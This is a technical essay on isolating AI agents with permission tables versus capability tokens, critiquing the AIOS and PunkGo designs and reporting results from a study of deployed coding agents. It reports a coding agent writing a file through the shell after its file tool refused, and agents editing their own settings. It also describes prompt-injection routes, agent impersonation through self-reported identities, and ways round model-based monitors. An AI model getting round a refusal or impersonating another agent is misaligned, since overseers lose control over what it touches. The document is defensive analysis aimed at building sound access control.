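# Capability tokens and permission tables for isolating AI agents

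## What has to be isolated, and two ways to record permission

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. On each pass, the model picks a next step, and the program carries it out with a tool such as a web browser or a payment service and returns the result to the model as text. An agent operating system is software that runs several agents side by side and manages their access to models, memory, tools and each other. *Towards an Agent Operating System*, by Steinder and Franke of IBM (2026), lists jobs for such a system that include routing tasks between agents, enforcing rules about who may call what, maintaining shared memory and keeping the system auditable. The paper puts these jobs in a layer beneath the agents because models do not reliably find and fix their own mistakes, and a sent email or a completed bank transfer is hard to take back.

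To enforce which agents may call what, the operating system needs a record of permissions. It can keep a permission table, which maps each agent's identity to what that agent may reach, and check the table at every request. Or it can give each agent capabilities, which are unforgeable references to particular resources, with the rights to use them, and let the agent act only through the capabilities it holds.

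### Three agents in one firm

For example, a small firm runs three agents. A research agent reads the web and keeps notes. A mail agent reads and sends messages on the firm's account and keeps an address book. A payments agent moves money out of the bank account and keeps a ledger. The mail agent may also read the research notes to quote from them, and it may ask the payments agent to pay invoices that arrive by mail.

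The research agent reads web pages that strangers wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection. In this attack, someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The model receives the user's instructions and the text it reads as one stream, so it may follow the planted instructions as though the user had given them.

Suppose the research agent reads a web page that contains an instruction to transfer money. If the three agents share one set of credentials, the research agent can make the transfer itself. If the operating system isolates them, the research agent cannot access the bank account, but it can still copy a false invoice into its notes, where the mail agent may find it and pass it on for payment. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), which builds agent isolation on a small, formally verified operating-system kernel, makes the general point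 that text read by one agent can influence another, so agents working together can do more than any one of them could alone.

Isolation matters even when nobody is attacking the agent. Steinder and Franke describe an agent that takes "clean up old records" as permission for a bulk deletion. Narrow permissions would limit the damage, but they are hard to write in advance because an agent chooses its tools as it works. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* observes that developers therefore usually give an agent more access than any one task needs.

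### The access matrix

*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) describes the standard model of who may access what, an access matrix that predates all of these systems. The matrix A has a row for each active party, which Lampson called a "domain", and a column for each protected object. The cell A[i, j] holds the set of rights that party i has over object j, such as "read" or "write". For the firm, the rows are agents and the columns are resources.

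| | Web | Research notes | Mail account | Address book | Bank account | Ledger | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research agent** | read | read, write | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Mail agent** | – | read | read, send | read, write | – | – | ask |
| **Payments agent** | – | – | – | – | pay | read, write | – |

The payments agent appears twice because other agents can call it, so it is a resource as well as a user of resources. The columns are chosen by convention, and the choice limits what the matrix can express. With a single column for the ledger, the firm cannot let the mail agent see one invoice and hide the rest. Steinder and Franke find the same fault in current agent memory, where permissions cover a whole store but agents need them for individual records.

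Most cells of a real matrix are empty, as 13 of these 21 are, so systems store it by column or by row. Each column is an access-control list. The list for the research notes contains the research agent (read, write) and the mail agent (read). Each row lists everything one agent holds, and the mail agent's row has four entries. Lampson also considered one global table of triples (party, object, rights) but thought it usually impractical. For example, a public file would need an entry for every party, and the system may need to look up quickly what one party can reach. Storing rows makes that lookup direct. Each entry in a row pairs an object with the rights to it. Lampson called this pair a capability, a term already used in work such as Dennis and Van Horn's of 1966.

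A permission table keyed by agent identity also stores rows, and it lets a system look up what the mail agent may reach as quickly as a list of capabilities does. If a capability were only a pair in a stored row, the two designs would be identical.

### What a capability adds to a stored row

Under a permission table, the mail agent makes a request by naming an operation and a resource, such as "send" and the mail account. The operating system establishes who is asking, finds the entry for that identity, and checks whether it includes "send". This check is reliable only if the identity is genuine. In Lampson's example, a process named 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45, 9, and the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. The system attaches the first number, and the sender cannot alter it.

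Under the capability design, the mail agent presents a capability for the mail account. The capability both identifies the account and grants the right to use it, so the system can check the request without looking up who the agent is. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may access the object it names. The ticket may be a handle that refers to the real entry, kept in memory that only the kernel can change, or a capability token, which is a capability carried as data, such as a signed message.

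Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) used this point in *Capability Myths Demolished* to argue against treating the two designs as equivalent. They drew the stored references as arrows. In an access-control list, the arrows run from the resource to the parties that may use it, so those parties need a separate set of names, such as file names, to say which resource they mean, and these names carry no authority. A capability points from the party to the resource, so it can both identify the resource and authorize its use. They added that the matrix is a snapshot that leaves out the rules by which cells change, so two systems with identical matrices today can differ completely in who can hand a right to whom tomorrow.

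A table leaves in place what they call ambient authority, which is power that a program has because of who it is and uses merely by naming a resource. They compare it to a building whose doors have no keys and open for anyone they deem worthy. The ordinary Unix call for opening a file works this way, since the program supplies a file name and no credential. Storing the permissions by row does not fix this, because the program still does not select which of its permissions to use. The practical danger is the confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its own authority for a party that lacks it.

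Ambient authority is now common in agent software. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), every tool process and sub-agent that an agent starts inherits the agent's credentials, as do the servers that supply its tools. Any other process running under the same user account can read those credentials. If the firm's payments agent starts a helper program to convert a date, the helper can access the bank account.

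With capabilities, the payments agent could start the helper and give it no capabilities, or only part of what it holds. Passing on a grant narrower than one's own is called attenuation. For example, the mail agent, which may read and write the address book, can give the research agent a capability that only allows reading. A table can record the same permission, but someone with the power to edit the table has to add the entry, and the research agent needs an identity for the entry to name. Giving each agent an identity is awkward when agents start sub-agents in the middle of a task, as Steinder and Franke expect them to. In 2003, Miller and colleagues knew of no access-control-list system that treated individual running processes as separate parties. In practice, the processes shared a user account's identity and had all of its permissions.

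Capabilities also have drawbacks. Saltzer and Schroeder compared a permission table to a store clerk who checks customers against a list, and a capability to a key that opens a lock for whoever has it. The clerk has to search the list each time, which is slow under heavy traffic. The lock is quick, but the system then needs a way to prevent forged keys and control how people pass keys around. The lock also doesn't record how someone got the key, so a firm that must explain to its bank which agent ordered a transfer would need a separate record of that.

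Saltzer and Schroeder noted that most real systems contain both lists and tickets. People set permissions in a list, the system checks that list to issue temporary tickets, and a faster, lower-level mechanism accepts the tickets. When a program opens a file, for example, the system checks the program's right once and returns a handle for every later read. The drawback is that the two records have to agree. If the firm removes the mail agent from the list while the agent still holds a working ticket, the change has no effect until the ticket expires or somebody cancels it.

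### When nothing grants the request

How a system handles a request that no permission covers is a separate choice from where it keeps its permissions. Under default deny, the system refuses any request that isn't explicitly granted, while the opposite rule allows any request that isn't explicitly forbidden. Combining the two choices gives four cases.

| | Refuse when nothing matches | Allow when nothing matches |
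|---|---|---|
| **Permission table** | The payments agent has no entry for the web, so it cannot browse. | The payments agent can browse until somebody writes an entry that forbids it. |
| **Capability** | An agent without a capability for the web has nothing to present, so it cannot browse. | Impossible in a pure capability system: the agent would need another route to the web, by name alone. |

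A system with a permission table can therefore refuse requests by default, as in Lampson's 1971 example, where a file handler looked up the cell for the party and the file, and refused to read the file if "read" was missing. A pure capability system has no separate default to set, because a request without a capability does not identify any resource. The bottom right cell describes a mixed system, in which agents hold capabilities for some resources and reach others through ambient authority. People may call such a system capability-based even if its agents can still reach the bank account without a capability.

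Saltzer and Schroeder credited the principle of refusing access by default to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965, and argued that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If the firm forgets to grant the mail agent access to the address book, the agent fails at its first message and somebody fixes the entry the same day. If the system instead allows access by default and the firm forgets to forbid the research agent the bank account, everything works normally, and the gap may stay open until an attacker finds it. The argument applies well to agents because they keep gaining tools, and refusing by default keeps each new tool closed until someone grants access. But the argument covers only missing entries. If an administrator tires of refusals and grants the research agent everything, the system no longer isolates that agent, even though it still refuses by default.

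### The part that does the checking

Either design needs a component that stands between the agents and the resources and passes judgement on each request. Security engineers call it a reference monitor, and they put three tests to it:

- No request can bypass it.
- No program it controls can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to verify that it works correctly.

The firm fails the first test if the payments agent keeps the bank's access key in its own settings, because the agent, or anything it starts, can then call the bank directly without being checked against the permission table. Saltzer and Schroeder named their version of this requirement complete mediation, and it covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.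 *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires the same of agent architectures, where a lower layer that the agent cannot bypass has to mediate any consequential action.

An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never pay an invoice above 500 euros", fails the second test because it sits in the same stream of text as the attacker's instructions and has no special force there. Steinder and Franke write that the platform "must enforce what the agent's prompts can only request". Using a second language model as a guard helps less than it seems to. *Ring-0 by Default* describes a model-based monitor that refuses when it breaks down, which is safe, but the monitor reads text the agent controls, so whoever steers the agent can also send text to the monitor. Steinder and Franke object to such guards because they add randomness to a decision that should come out the same way every time.

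The third test concerns the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. A smaller base leaves less to inspect. If a language model makes access decisions, it is part of the base, and nobody can yet check a large model line by line as engineers check a small kernel. The test does not inherently favour capabilities, since a short program that looks up permissions in a table and refuses by default can pass, while a capability system with a large implementation can fail.

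### Where the comparison comes from

The wording of the contrast between the two designs comes from *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), which mainly argues that people are entitled to a complete and tamper-evident record of what AI agents do on their own computers. The paper presents PunkGo, a kernel that keeps such a record, and compares it in a table with AIOS, which Zhang calls the leading agent operating system. For isolation, the table lists "Permission hashmap" (a hashmap is a common data structure for fast lookup) under AIOS and "Capability, default deny" under PunkGo.

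The entry for AIOS describes only where permissions are stored, while the entry for PunkGo also covers what happens when no permission matches. This difference does not imply that a hashmap allows requests by default. "Capability" is also a loose label for PunkGo's design, because the kernel checks each request against a set of permissions it stores for that agent. That set is closer to a row of the matrix than to an object the agent presents.

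Zhang describes the comparison in the row as qualitative, and no experiment supports it. Zhang considers a direct speed comparison meaningless because the two systems work at different layers. The paper does test PunkGo's boundary, using an agent that may modify only the files in one folder. All seven cases, including attempts on other targets and on privileged parts of the system, came out as expected. This is fair evidence that PunkGo applies its own rule, at least in those cases, but Zhang did not run them on AIOS. Agents act outside PunkGo's kernel and then submit the result to be recorded, and Zhang leaves the sandboxing of those actions to the agent's side. A refusal by the kernel therefore keeps an entry out of the log but may not have stopped the action.

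## Keeping permissions in a table

The "Permission hashmap" in Zhang's comparison belongs to AIOS, an agent operating system from Rutgers University. *AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's design and includes code for most of its parts. Agents send their requests to a central program, the AIOS kernel, which breaks each request into system calls, such as generating text, reading memory or running a tool. A scheduler queues these calls, and a separate manager carries out each kind. The AIOS kernel runs as ordinary software on top of a conventional operating system, so it lacks the hardware protection that the word "kernel" usually implies.

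One part of it, the access manager, holds the permission table. It also asks the user to confirm operations that are hard to undo.

### What the AIOS table records

In AIOS, each agent has a privilege group, which lists the agents that may access its data. That data includes the agent's memory, its past exchanges with the language model and the logs of the tools it used. The table is a hashmap from each agent's number to its group. Suppose the firm's research agent is number 1, the mail agent is number 2 and the payments agent is number 3. To let the mail agent read the research notes, the firm adds 2 to agent 1's group, and the table becomes {1: [2]}.

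The AIOS table is keyed by the agent that owns the data, so it stores the columns of the access matrix, and each privilege group is an access-control list. The paper's description of the hashmap as mapping each agent to "its assigned privilege group" is ambiguous, because the group could also be the agents that agent is allowed to reach. The code is clearer, since `add_privilege` takes a source agent and a target agent and adds the source to the target's list.

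This table can hold only three of the seven columns in the firm's matrix: the research notes, the address book and the ledger, which are data that one agent keeps. Both numbers in an entry refer to agents, so no entry can mention the web, the mail account or the bank account.

Even there the table records less than the matrix does. Mei and colleagues write that the access manager controls read and write permissions, but a group is a plain list of agents that doesn't record which of the two rights each one has. The mail agent should only read the research notes, but its entry would also let it change them. An entry covers everything the target agent stores, cannot be limited to one record, and has no expiry date. The printed code also has no function for removing an agent from a group, although revoking a permission in this kind of table only requires deleting an entry.

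The confirmation step also has gaps. Mei and colleagues intend it for irreversible operations such as deleting a file, overwriting one or changing an agent's privileges. The printed function, `ask_permission`, receives the agent's number and a description of the operation, but the on-screen message includes neither and only asks for a yes or a no. If several agents are running, the user cannot tell whether they are agreeing to delete an old research note or overwrite the ledger. The function treats every answer other than "yes" as a refusal, which is the safer choice. But `add_privilege` never calls `ask_permission`, so the printed code changes an agent's privileges without the intended confirmation.

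### The lookup error in the printed check

The function that decides requests is `check_access`. It takes two numbers: `sid`, the source agent that wants access, and `tid`, the target agent that owns the data. According to its comment, it checks whether the source agent is in the target agent's group. The line that does the work is:

`if sid in self.privilege_map.get(sid):`

The inner part, `self.privilege_map.get(sid)`, fetches the group stored under the requesting agent's number. The outer part tests whether the requesting agent is in that group, and the function returns True if it is and False if it isn't. The function body never uses the target, `tid`, so the check only tests whether an agent belongs to its own group, and the result is the same whichever agent's data it wants.

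If the table is {1: [2]} and the mail agent asks for the research notes, the function looks under number 2, where no group is stored, so Python returns None. Testing whether 2 is in None raises an error, so the function neither allows nor refuses the request. The outcome then depends on the surrounding code. If nothing handles the error, the request fails, even though the firm gave the mail agent permission. If the code catches the error and carries on, the request succeeds, but so would the same request from the payments agent, which has no permission at all.

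The mail agent needs to read its own memory, and the access manager has no separate rule for owners, so a developer who saw this error would probably add the missing entry by putting the mail agent in its own group. The table is now {1: [2], 2: [2]}. The request for the research notes succeeds, but so does every other request the mail agent makes, including one for the payments agent's ledger. A request with a target number that belongs to no agent would also pass. A test that only checked that the mail agent could read the notes would miss the problem.

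The correction is short:

`return sid in self.privilege_map.get(tid, [])`

The function now looks up the target's group. If the target has no group, the lookup returns an empty list, and since no agent is in an empty list, the function refuses.

| Table | Request | Printed check | Corrected check |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1: [2]} | Mail agent to research notes | error | allow |
| {1: [2]} | Payments agent to research notes | error | refuse |
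| {1: [2]} | Research agent to ledger | refuse | refuse |
| {1: [2], 2: [2]} | Mail agent to research notes | allow | allow |
| {1: [2], 2: [2]} | Mail agent to ledger | allow | refuse |

In the third row, the printed check gives the right answer by accident, because it finds a group under the research agent's own number and the research agent is not in that group.

Both versions use the same hashmap, but the corrected one refuses by default because of the empty list at the end of the line.

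### How much weight the listing can bear

The printed code is probably an illustration rather than the program that Mei and colleagues ran. Another listing in the same appendix pauses and resumes the language model's work. Its resume function takes a lock and then calls another function that waits for the same lock, so it would hang the first time it ran. The experiments used a scheduler that depends on pausing and resuming, so the working code for this must have been different from the printed version. The working access check may have been different too.

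The experiments cannot settle whether AIOS isolates agents, because none of them involved the access manager. Mei and colleagues measured how well agents did on standard benchmarks, how fast the system ran and how it performed with up to 2,000 agents. AIOS did well on these measures, and in one test it cut the time for a set of tasks from 152.1 minutes to 74.2.

Correcting the lookup would still leave two design problems. The first is that `check_access` receives the requesting agent's number as an argument, so its answer is only as reliable as the code that supplies the number. In Lampson's example, the system itself attached the sender's number, but the AIOS listing has no such step. An agent that can call the function, or influence the number passed to it, can impersonate any other agent.

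The other problem is that the code that handles data never calls the check. The printed function for reading memory takes an agent's number and a record's number and returns the record, with no parameter for who is asking. If the caller supplies the agent's number, it can read any agent's memory. If the kernel fills in the caller's own number, each agent can read only its own memory, whatever the table permits. The storage functions work the same way. The function that runs tools uses only the tool's name and parameters, so it would run a payment tool for the research agent as well as the payments agent. Mei and colleagues do write that the kernel verifies access rights before it executes operations, so the check may happen in code that the paper leaves out.

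### The state of the AIOS project

The project's later documents describe access control as unfinished. AIOS's *Access*, a page in its documentation, repeats the paper's account of privilege groups and adds two lists, both marked "TBD". A static list would come with each agent at installation and change only if the developer changed it. A dynamic list would be created when an agent starts running and would change as other agents came and went. The dynamic list would matter because agents that start sub-agents mid-task make any fixed list out of date. The page also says the access manager is still under development. AIOS's README, which records a major code refactor in March 2025, lists user registration, user verification and data privacy among the techniques for a deployment mode that is still in progress.

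In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined the public code and documentation of several agent systems as of May 2026. They describe the AIOS kernel as a web server that runs user-submitted agents in threads inside its own process and also accepts HTTP requests from agents running elsewhere. They found no authentication on those requests, and they call the permission manager a stub, meaning a placeholder that does not yet manage permissions.

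Zou and colleagues are proposing a rival system, and they present their ratings as unaudited qualitative judgements. But the main facts are easy to check against the code, and another description of it is consistent with them. Context7's *AIOS*, a machine-generated summary of the repository, also describes submitted agents as running in a pool of threads. In its examples, a request to the server carries the agent's name in an ordinary text field that the sender fills in, so the research agent could write "payments_agent" there. The summary covers modules for the language model, memory, storage, tools and scheduling, and doesn't mention an access manager. This is only weak evidence that the module is absent, since a summary can omit things, but it is consistent with the description of a stub.

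The README's launch command also makes the server listen on every network interface of the machine, so other computers can send it requests unless a firewall blocks them. Even with a correct table, the server would then be checking permissions for names that strangers had supplied.

### A table inside the agents' own process

Threads in one process share memory, so an agent that runs in a thread of the AIOS server can reach the objects the server uses, including a permission table. Python does not stop one part of a program from changing another. The agent's code could add an entry to the table, replace the checking function with one that always returns True, or skip the table and call the memory manager directly. Such a table fails two of the three tests for a reference monitor, those on tampering and bypassing, even if the lookup is well written.

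An attacker must be able to run code in that process, which planted text alone may not allow. If the research agent's model can only choose from a fixed set of tools, a malicious web page can make it misuse those tools but cannot edit the server's memory. The danger is greater if one of the tools runs Python code inside the server, or if the agent itself is malicious. A malicious agent is a realistic possibility because AIOS offers a hub where users download agents published by others.

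AIOS's arrangement is common. Zou and colleagues make the same criticism of SmythOS, an open-source runtime whose permission lists distinguish reading, writing and ownership. Its table is finer-grained than AIOS's, but it sits in the same process as the agents, and any code that reaches the underlying storage object can bypass it. Zou and colleagues also cite Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which, according to its documentation, governs agents at the application level and does not isolate them as an operating-system kernel would.

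The usual remedy is to run each agent in a separate process. The conventional operating system then keeps the agent's code out of the table's memory, and the agent can only send requests through a channel that the permission system controls. However, every request then has to cross between processes, and developers have to package agents separately. Capabilities stored as ordinary Python objects in shared memory need the same separation, because they are just as exposed as a table.

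### Permission checks in deployed coding agents

This weakness extends beyond research prototypes. For *Ring-0 by Default*, published in October 2026, researchers looked for the protections of an operating system in agents that developers use every day. They used standard operating-system textbooks to compile a checklist of 116 mechanisms in 19 groups, such as files, identity and networking. For each mechanism, they looked for a counterpart in the agents and judged whether that counterpart worked as the mechanism does in an operating system.

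| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works essentially as in an operating system | 11 |
| Degraded | Present, but only the model's compliance or an avoidable check protects it | 26 |
| Missing | No counterpart found | 65 |
| Mutated | Exists with a different meaning, so the usual reasoning fails | 14 |

The paper also marks nine features as having no equivalent in an operating system. One is tokens, since they are a computing resource that also costs money.

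For 84 of the 116 mechanisms, the researchers based their verdicts on their own analysis of product documentation and design. They tested 25 in thirteen experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Each run used a fresh container without internet access. In some runs, a script issued tool calls in place of the language model, which showed what the surrounding software would block whatever the model chose. In others, a real model made the choices, and the researchers ran each of those set-ups five times. They judged the results by the final state of the container, not by the agent's own report. Sixteen of the 25 results matched the analysis, seven made it more precise, and two changed a verdict from missing to degraded.

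In the experiments, permission checks tended to sit in individual tools. In one agent's least restrictive mode, the file tool still refused to write outside the working folder, but a shell command could write there. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The model was trying to finish its task and was not under attack. Similarly, two of the agents checked network addresses in their built-in tool for fetching pages but not in the shell.

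A permission table can fail in the same way. If the firm's table bars the mail agent from the ledger but the agent has a shell that can open the ledger's file, the entry has no effect.

The records themselves were also exposed, because in the least restricted mode all three agents could write to their own settings files in five runs out of five. The study did not test whether the agents would then follow the changed settings. In 45 runs across the three products and their permission modes, a sub-agent could write outside the working folder if and only if the agent that started it could.

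These results apply to particular versions of three products, running one model unattended. Some of the stricter modes did better. For example, Codex CLI's default mode uses a sandbox enforced by the operating system, and Claude Code asks for approval. By the paper's calculation, five identical results out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57 percent. The scripted runs are firmer evidence, because the software either blocks an action or doesn't.

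### What a sound table needs

Agents must not be able to modify the permission table or the code that checks it. The system must also identify which agent is making a request without relying on the agent's own claim. In Zou and colleagues' proposed design, a separate kernel holds each agent's cryptographic key and signs on its behalf. The agent never handles the key, so an attacker who takes over the research agent cannot use it to obtain the payments agent's key. For agents on a single machine, it may be enough to run each one in its own process and have the operating system report which process sent a request.

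Every route to a resource has to pass through the check. Agent OS Kernel, a small open-source project unrelated to the AgentKernel paper, does this by keeping executable code out of tool definitions and running all tools through a single function that consults the policy first. A developer who adds a tool therefore cannot forget to add the check. This stops an agent from using one tool to do what another tool blocked, provided the policy also covers what a general tool such as a shell can do. Because the project is a Python package, agents that run their own code in the same process still need a barrier of the kind described above.

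The entries need enough detail to express what the firm wants. At a minimum, they should name the agent, the resource and the right, which AIOS's groups do not. In AgentScope, a framework for building agents, each rule matches a tool and a pattern for the particular call, and the outcomes include allow, deny and ask the user. The firm could allow the payments agent to pay known suppliers and require it to ask before paying anyone else. AgentScope also records where each rule came from, such as the user's settings, the project's settings or the current session, which helps when somebody finds a surprising permission and needs to know who added it.

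Larger organisations may have several tables that apply to the same agent. Zou and colleagues would allow only what all of them allow. If the developer's list is S_dev, the operator's is S_ops and the current context permits S_ctx, the effective permissions are

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

Suppose the developer of the mail agent allows it to read mail, send mail and read notes, and the firm allows only the first two. While the agent is handling a message from a stranger, the context allows only reading. The intersection of the three lists leaves only reading mail. If the system used the union instead, the agent would keep all three permissions, and one overly permissive list could override the restrictions in the others. With an intersection, however, any one list can block legitimate work, and somebody has to find out which list is responsible.

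### Where tables do well

Looking up a permission in a table is fast. Saltzer and Schroeder's store clerk had to search a list for each customer, but a hashmap lookup goes almost directly to the right entry and takes barely longer as the table grows. The printed AIOS code loses some of this speed by storing each group as a Python list and searching it item by item, which a set would avoid. Agent OS Kernel's developers report more than 77,000 operations per second, with 99 percent taking less than a tenth of a millisecond. By contrast, agents in a heavily loaded AIOS experiment waited three minutes on average for a response from the language model. Lookup time is therefore a poor reason to prefer capabilities for agents, even if it matters in a conventional kernel that handles millions of requests.

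A table also gives people one place to read and change permissions. The firm can find out which agents may reach the ledger by reading one entry in an AIOS-style table. It has to check every group to find everything the mail agent may reach, though a program can do this quickly or keep a second index. If the system consults the table at each request, a change takes effect at the next request. Anyone who can edit the table can grant any permission, which makes it an obvious target, so the firm has to guard the right to edit it as carefully as it guards the bank account.

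Finally, tables are familiar to administrators, who already manage file permissions and firewalls through lists of rules and can apply the same habits to agents. Agent OS Kernel keeps its rules in a text file that a colleague can review before a change takes effect, and it includes a command to validate the file. Validation can catch a malformed entry, but it would not catch a fault like the one in the AIOS listing, where the entries are correct and the lookup is wrong. To find that kind of fault, the firm has to test requests that the system should refuse, such as a request from the mail agent for the ledger.

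## Refusing whatever no rule allows

PunkGo, the other system in Zhang's comparison, keeps a list of what each agent may change and rejects any change not on it. Its kernel is an ordinary program, written in Rust, that runs on the user's machine. Humans and agents both count as "actors", and each action an actor takes has one of four types: observe (read), create, mutate (change) or execute (run). Each action also has a target, written like a file path, such as `workspace/docs/report.md`.

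### PunkGo's rule

Whoever creates an actor also declares its writability set, a list of pairs that each join a pattern for targets to an action type. In a pattern, `*` stands for any characters up to the next slash, while `**` stands for any characters including slashes. Zhang writes W(p) for the set belonging to actor p and states default deny as an axiom. The kernel rejects an action A by actor p unless W(p) contains some pair (pat, t) for which

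target(A) ∈ match(pat) and type(A) = t

A single entry must match both the action an actor wants to take and the thing it wants to act on. To change anything, an agent needs both a matching entry and an envelope, which is a temporary authorization with a budget.

Entries can only grant permission, so their order doesn't matter and a reviewer can judge each one without reading the rest. But exceptions are awkward to write. To let an agent change everything in `workspace` except one folder, the firm has to list all the other folders.

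### Following requests through the code

The function that applies the rule is `check_writable_boundary`, in a source file called `boundary.rs` that PunkGo's developers have published. It works through four steps and stops at the first that gives an answer:

1. If the action is observe, allow it.
2. If the target begins with `system/` or `ledger/`, which the kernel reserves for its own settings and records, allow the action if the actor holds the pattern `**`, and otherwise refuse it.
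3. Go through the actor's pairs and allow the action if one of them fits both the target and the action type.
4. Refuse, with an error that names the actor, the action and the target.

Suppose the firm's research agent has one entry, which lets it mutate `workspace/docs/*`. The payments agent keeps the firm's accounts in `workspace/accounts`.

| Request from the research agent | Decided at | Result |
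|---|---|---|
| mutate `workspace/docs/report.md` | step 3 | allow |
| create `workspace/docs/new.md` | step 4 | refuse: the target fits, the action type doesn't |
| mutate `workspace/docs/2026/report.md` | step 4 | refuse: `*` stops at the slash |
| mutate `workspace/accounts/may.csv` | step 4 | refuse: no pattern fits |
| mutate `system/config` | step 2 | refuse: the agent doesn't hold `**` |
| observe `workspace/accounts/may.csv` | step 1 | allow |
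| observe `system/config` | step 1 | allow |

The function fails safely for everything except reading. An actor with an empty list can change nothing, and a malformed pattern matches nothing, so a typing mistake in an entry usually causes a refusal. The printed AIOS check raised an error when it found no group, so the outcome depended on the surrounding code.

The function compares text without working out which file a path leads to. If the firm widened the entry to `workspace/docs/**`, the target `workspace/docs/../accounts/may.csv` would match, even though that path leads to the accounts on most systems. A separate validation step rejects empty targets but leaves other targets unchanged. Any program that acts on these targets should resolve the path before requesting permission.

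### A permission table by another name

To decide a request, the kernel searches the actor's stored record for an entry that matches the name in the request. If no entry allows the request, the kernel refuses it. The records form a permission table, in which each agent's record is one row of the access matrix. A hashmap from each agent's identity to its list of pairs would give the same answers.

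The agent holds no tokens and uses its permissions just by naming a target, which Miller and colleagues call ambient authority. It cannot choose which of its entries a request should rely on. The design also depends on correctly identifying who sent each request. In an example from PunkGo's README, a request is a short text message whose `actor_id` field contains "root", the name of the owner's all-powerful account. The README describes no step that links this field to the program that sent the message. The conventional operating system may restrict which programs can contact the kernel, but if the research agent is one of them, something still has to prevent it from putting "root" in that field.

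Zhang credits the capability concept to Dennis and Van Horn, but PunkGo uses mainly the idea of granting as little as possible. It leaves out the unforgeable reference, and its boundary check has no token to validate. Chio, another kernel for agents, is closer to the classical meaning. It validates signed capability tokens, including their time limits and whether they have been revoked.

Both systems use a permission table, so the isolation row in Zhang's table doesn't contrast two places to keep permissions. The systems differ in their entries and their default. A PunkGo entry can name any target and one kind of change, while an AIOS entry can name only another agent.

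### Reading is always allowed

The default-deny axiom covers all four action types, but step 1 of the code exempts observe. A second PunkGo source file contains two functions for read permissions, and both approve every request. According to a comment, the kernel currently serves a single user, and read limits will come when several people share it.

It isn't safe to let every agent read everything, even if the agents' one user has no secrets from themselves. If a malicious web page takes over the research agent, the agent can read the payment records that the kernel holds and put them into its next web request. PunkGo's rule would stop the agent from altering those records but not from leaking them. AIOS's map is meant for this case, but neither table could hold the firm's whole matrix.

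Observe actions also use no energy, the unit that PunkGo deducts from actors for their actions. In Zhang's benchmark, the kernel handled 450 observe actions a second. Each one is logged, so the firm could find out afterwards what the agent read through the kernel, but not which files it opened with its own tools and never reported.

### What the wildcard opens

Zhang reserves targets under `system/` and `ledger/` for root, but the code checks for root's pattern, not root's identity, so any actor that holds `**` passes. Step 2 also ignores the action type, so this function would let an agent whose only entry allows it to create `**` mutate `system/config`. When the kernel holds an action for human approval, the human answers by mutating a target under `ledger/hold/`, so the boundary check would not stop such an agent from approving its own request. Other checks, including the limits in the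 agent's envelope, may still stop it.

Nothing in the file prevents root from creating an agent like this. The file checks that a new actor's patterns stay within its creator's, but root's `**` covers every pattern, including another `**`.

That check has a fault when the creator has narrower permissions. It treats the new agent's pattern as a file name and tests whether the creator's pattern matches it. The pattern `workspace/docs/*` therefore matches `workspace/docs/**`, because the check reads the asterisks in the new pattern as ordinary characters. A colleague who may change only the files directly inside `workspace/docs` could create an agent that may also change everything in the subfolders. The published unit tests cover neither this case nor an agent that holds `**`.

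### Records of what agents report

PunkGo's developers describe the kernel as "a committer, not an executor". For an execute action, the agent runs the command itself and then submits an exit code, a fingerprint of the input and two fingerprints of the output. The kernel checks that each fingerprint consists of a short prefix followed by 64 hexadecimal digits, but not that it matches any real content, so an agent could submit random digits.

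Zhang defends this by comparing it to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Those logs record that an authority claims to have issued a certificate, without judging whether the certificate is correct. Similarly, PunkGo records who claimed what, when and under which authorization, and nobody can alter an entry unnoticed unless they control the machine. That would help the firm in a dispute with its bank, but it doesn't confine an agent that an attacker has taken over, since the agent can act without reporting it. The project is fairly open about this. On its GitHub page, it offers a verifiable receipt for every AI action, and its README lists "No a-priori restrictions" among its design principles, which fits poorly with default deny.

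Human approval has the same weakness. The creator of an envelope can mark some actions as needing a person's consent, and the kernel then holds any matching request until a human answers. According to the README, this happens before execution, but for execute actions that seems to conflict with the rest of the design. After approval, the kernel runs the original request through all its checks again, and one of them requires the exit code and output fingerprints, which exist only once the command has run. An honest agent would therefore have to run the command before asking, and the person would decide only whether the action enters the log.

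### Refused requests cost nothing

The kernel keeps no record of the requests it refuses. Zhang presents this as a deliberate trade-off and acknowledges that security audit systems usually log failed attempts, because a run of them suggests that someone is looking for a gap. Zhang argues that energy can take the place of these logs in PunkGo, because every attempt uses some and an agent that keeps probing will run out.

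The order of the kernel's own steps contradicts this. Each request goes through the following stages:

1. Check the actor, its boundary and its envelope.
2. Calculate the price.
3. Reserve that much energy.
4. Check the details of the submission.
5. Charge the energy.
6. Write the event to the log.
7. Return a receipt.

The boundary check is part of stage 1, and a failure at any stage ends the process. A request outside the agent's boundary therefore ends before the kernel calculates or charges a price. PunkGo's *Module runtime*, a documentation page for a later release, gives the same order.

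Energy does limit what an agent does within its boundary. In one of Zhang's tests, an agent had a budget of 100 and each change used 15. Six changes succeeded and left a balance of 10, and the kernel refused the seventh. When a human rejects a held request, the agent loses 20 percent of the reserved energy, rounded up, which came to 3 units for a change that would have used 15. So the argument works for an agent that floods a person with approval requests, but not for one that tries a thousand forbidden targets, because those attempts use no energy and leave no entry in the log.

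The missing entries matter because a refused request may be the earliest sign of an attack. If the research agent suddenly tried to change the accounts, the firm would want to know that day. Zhang mentions that the kernel could log refusals as free observe events, and a firm using PunkGo to detect attacks would need that option.

The log also omits requests that fail for lack of energy. Because agents act outside the kernel, an agent that has spent its energy budget may still be able to act, and the log will not include anything it does after that point.

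### Tests, timings and proofs

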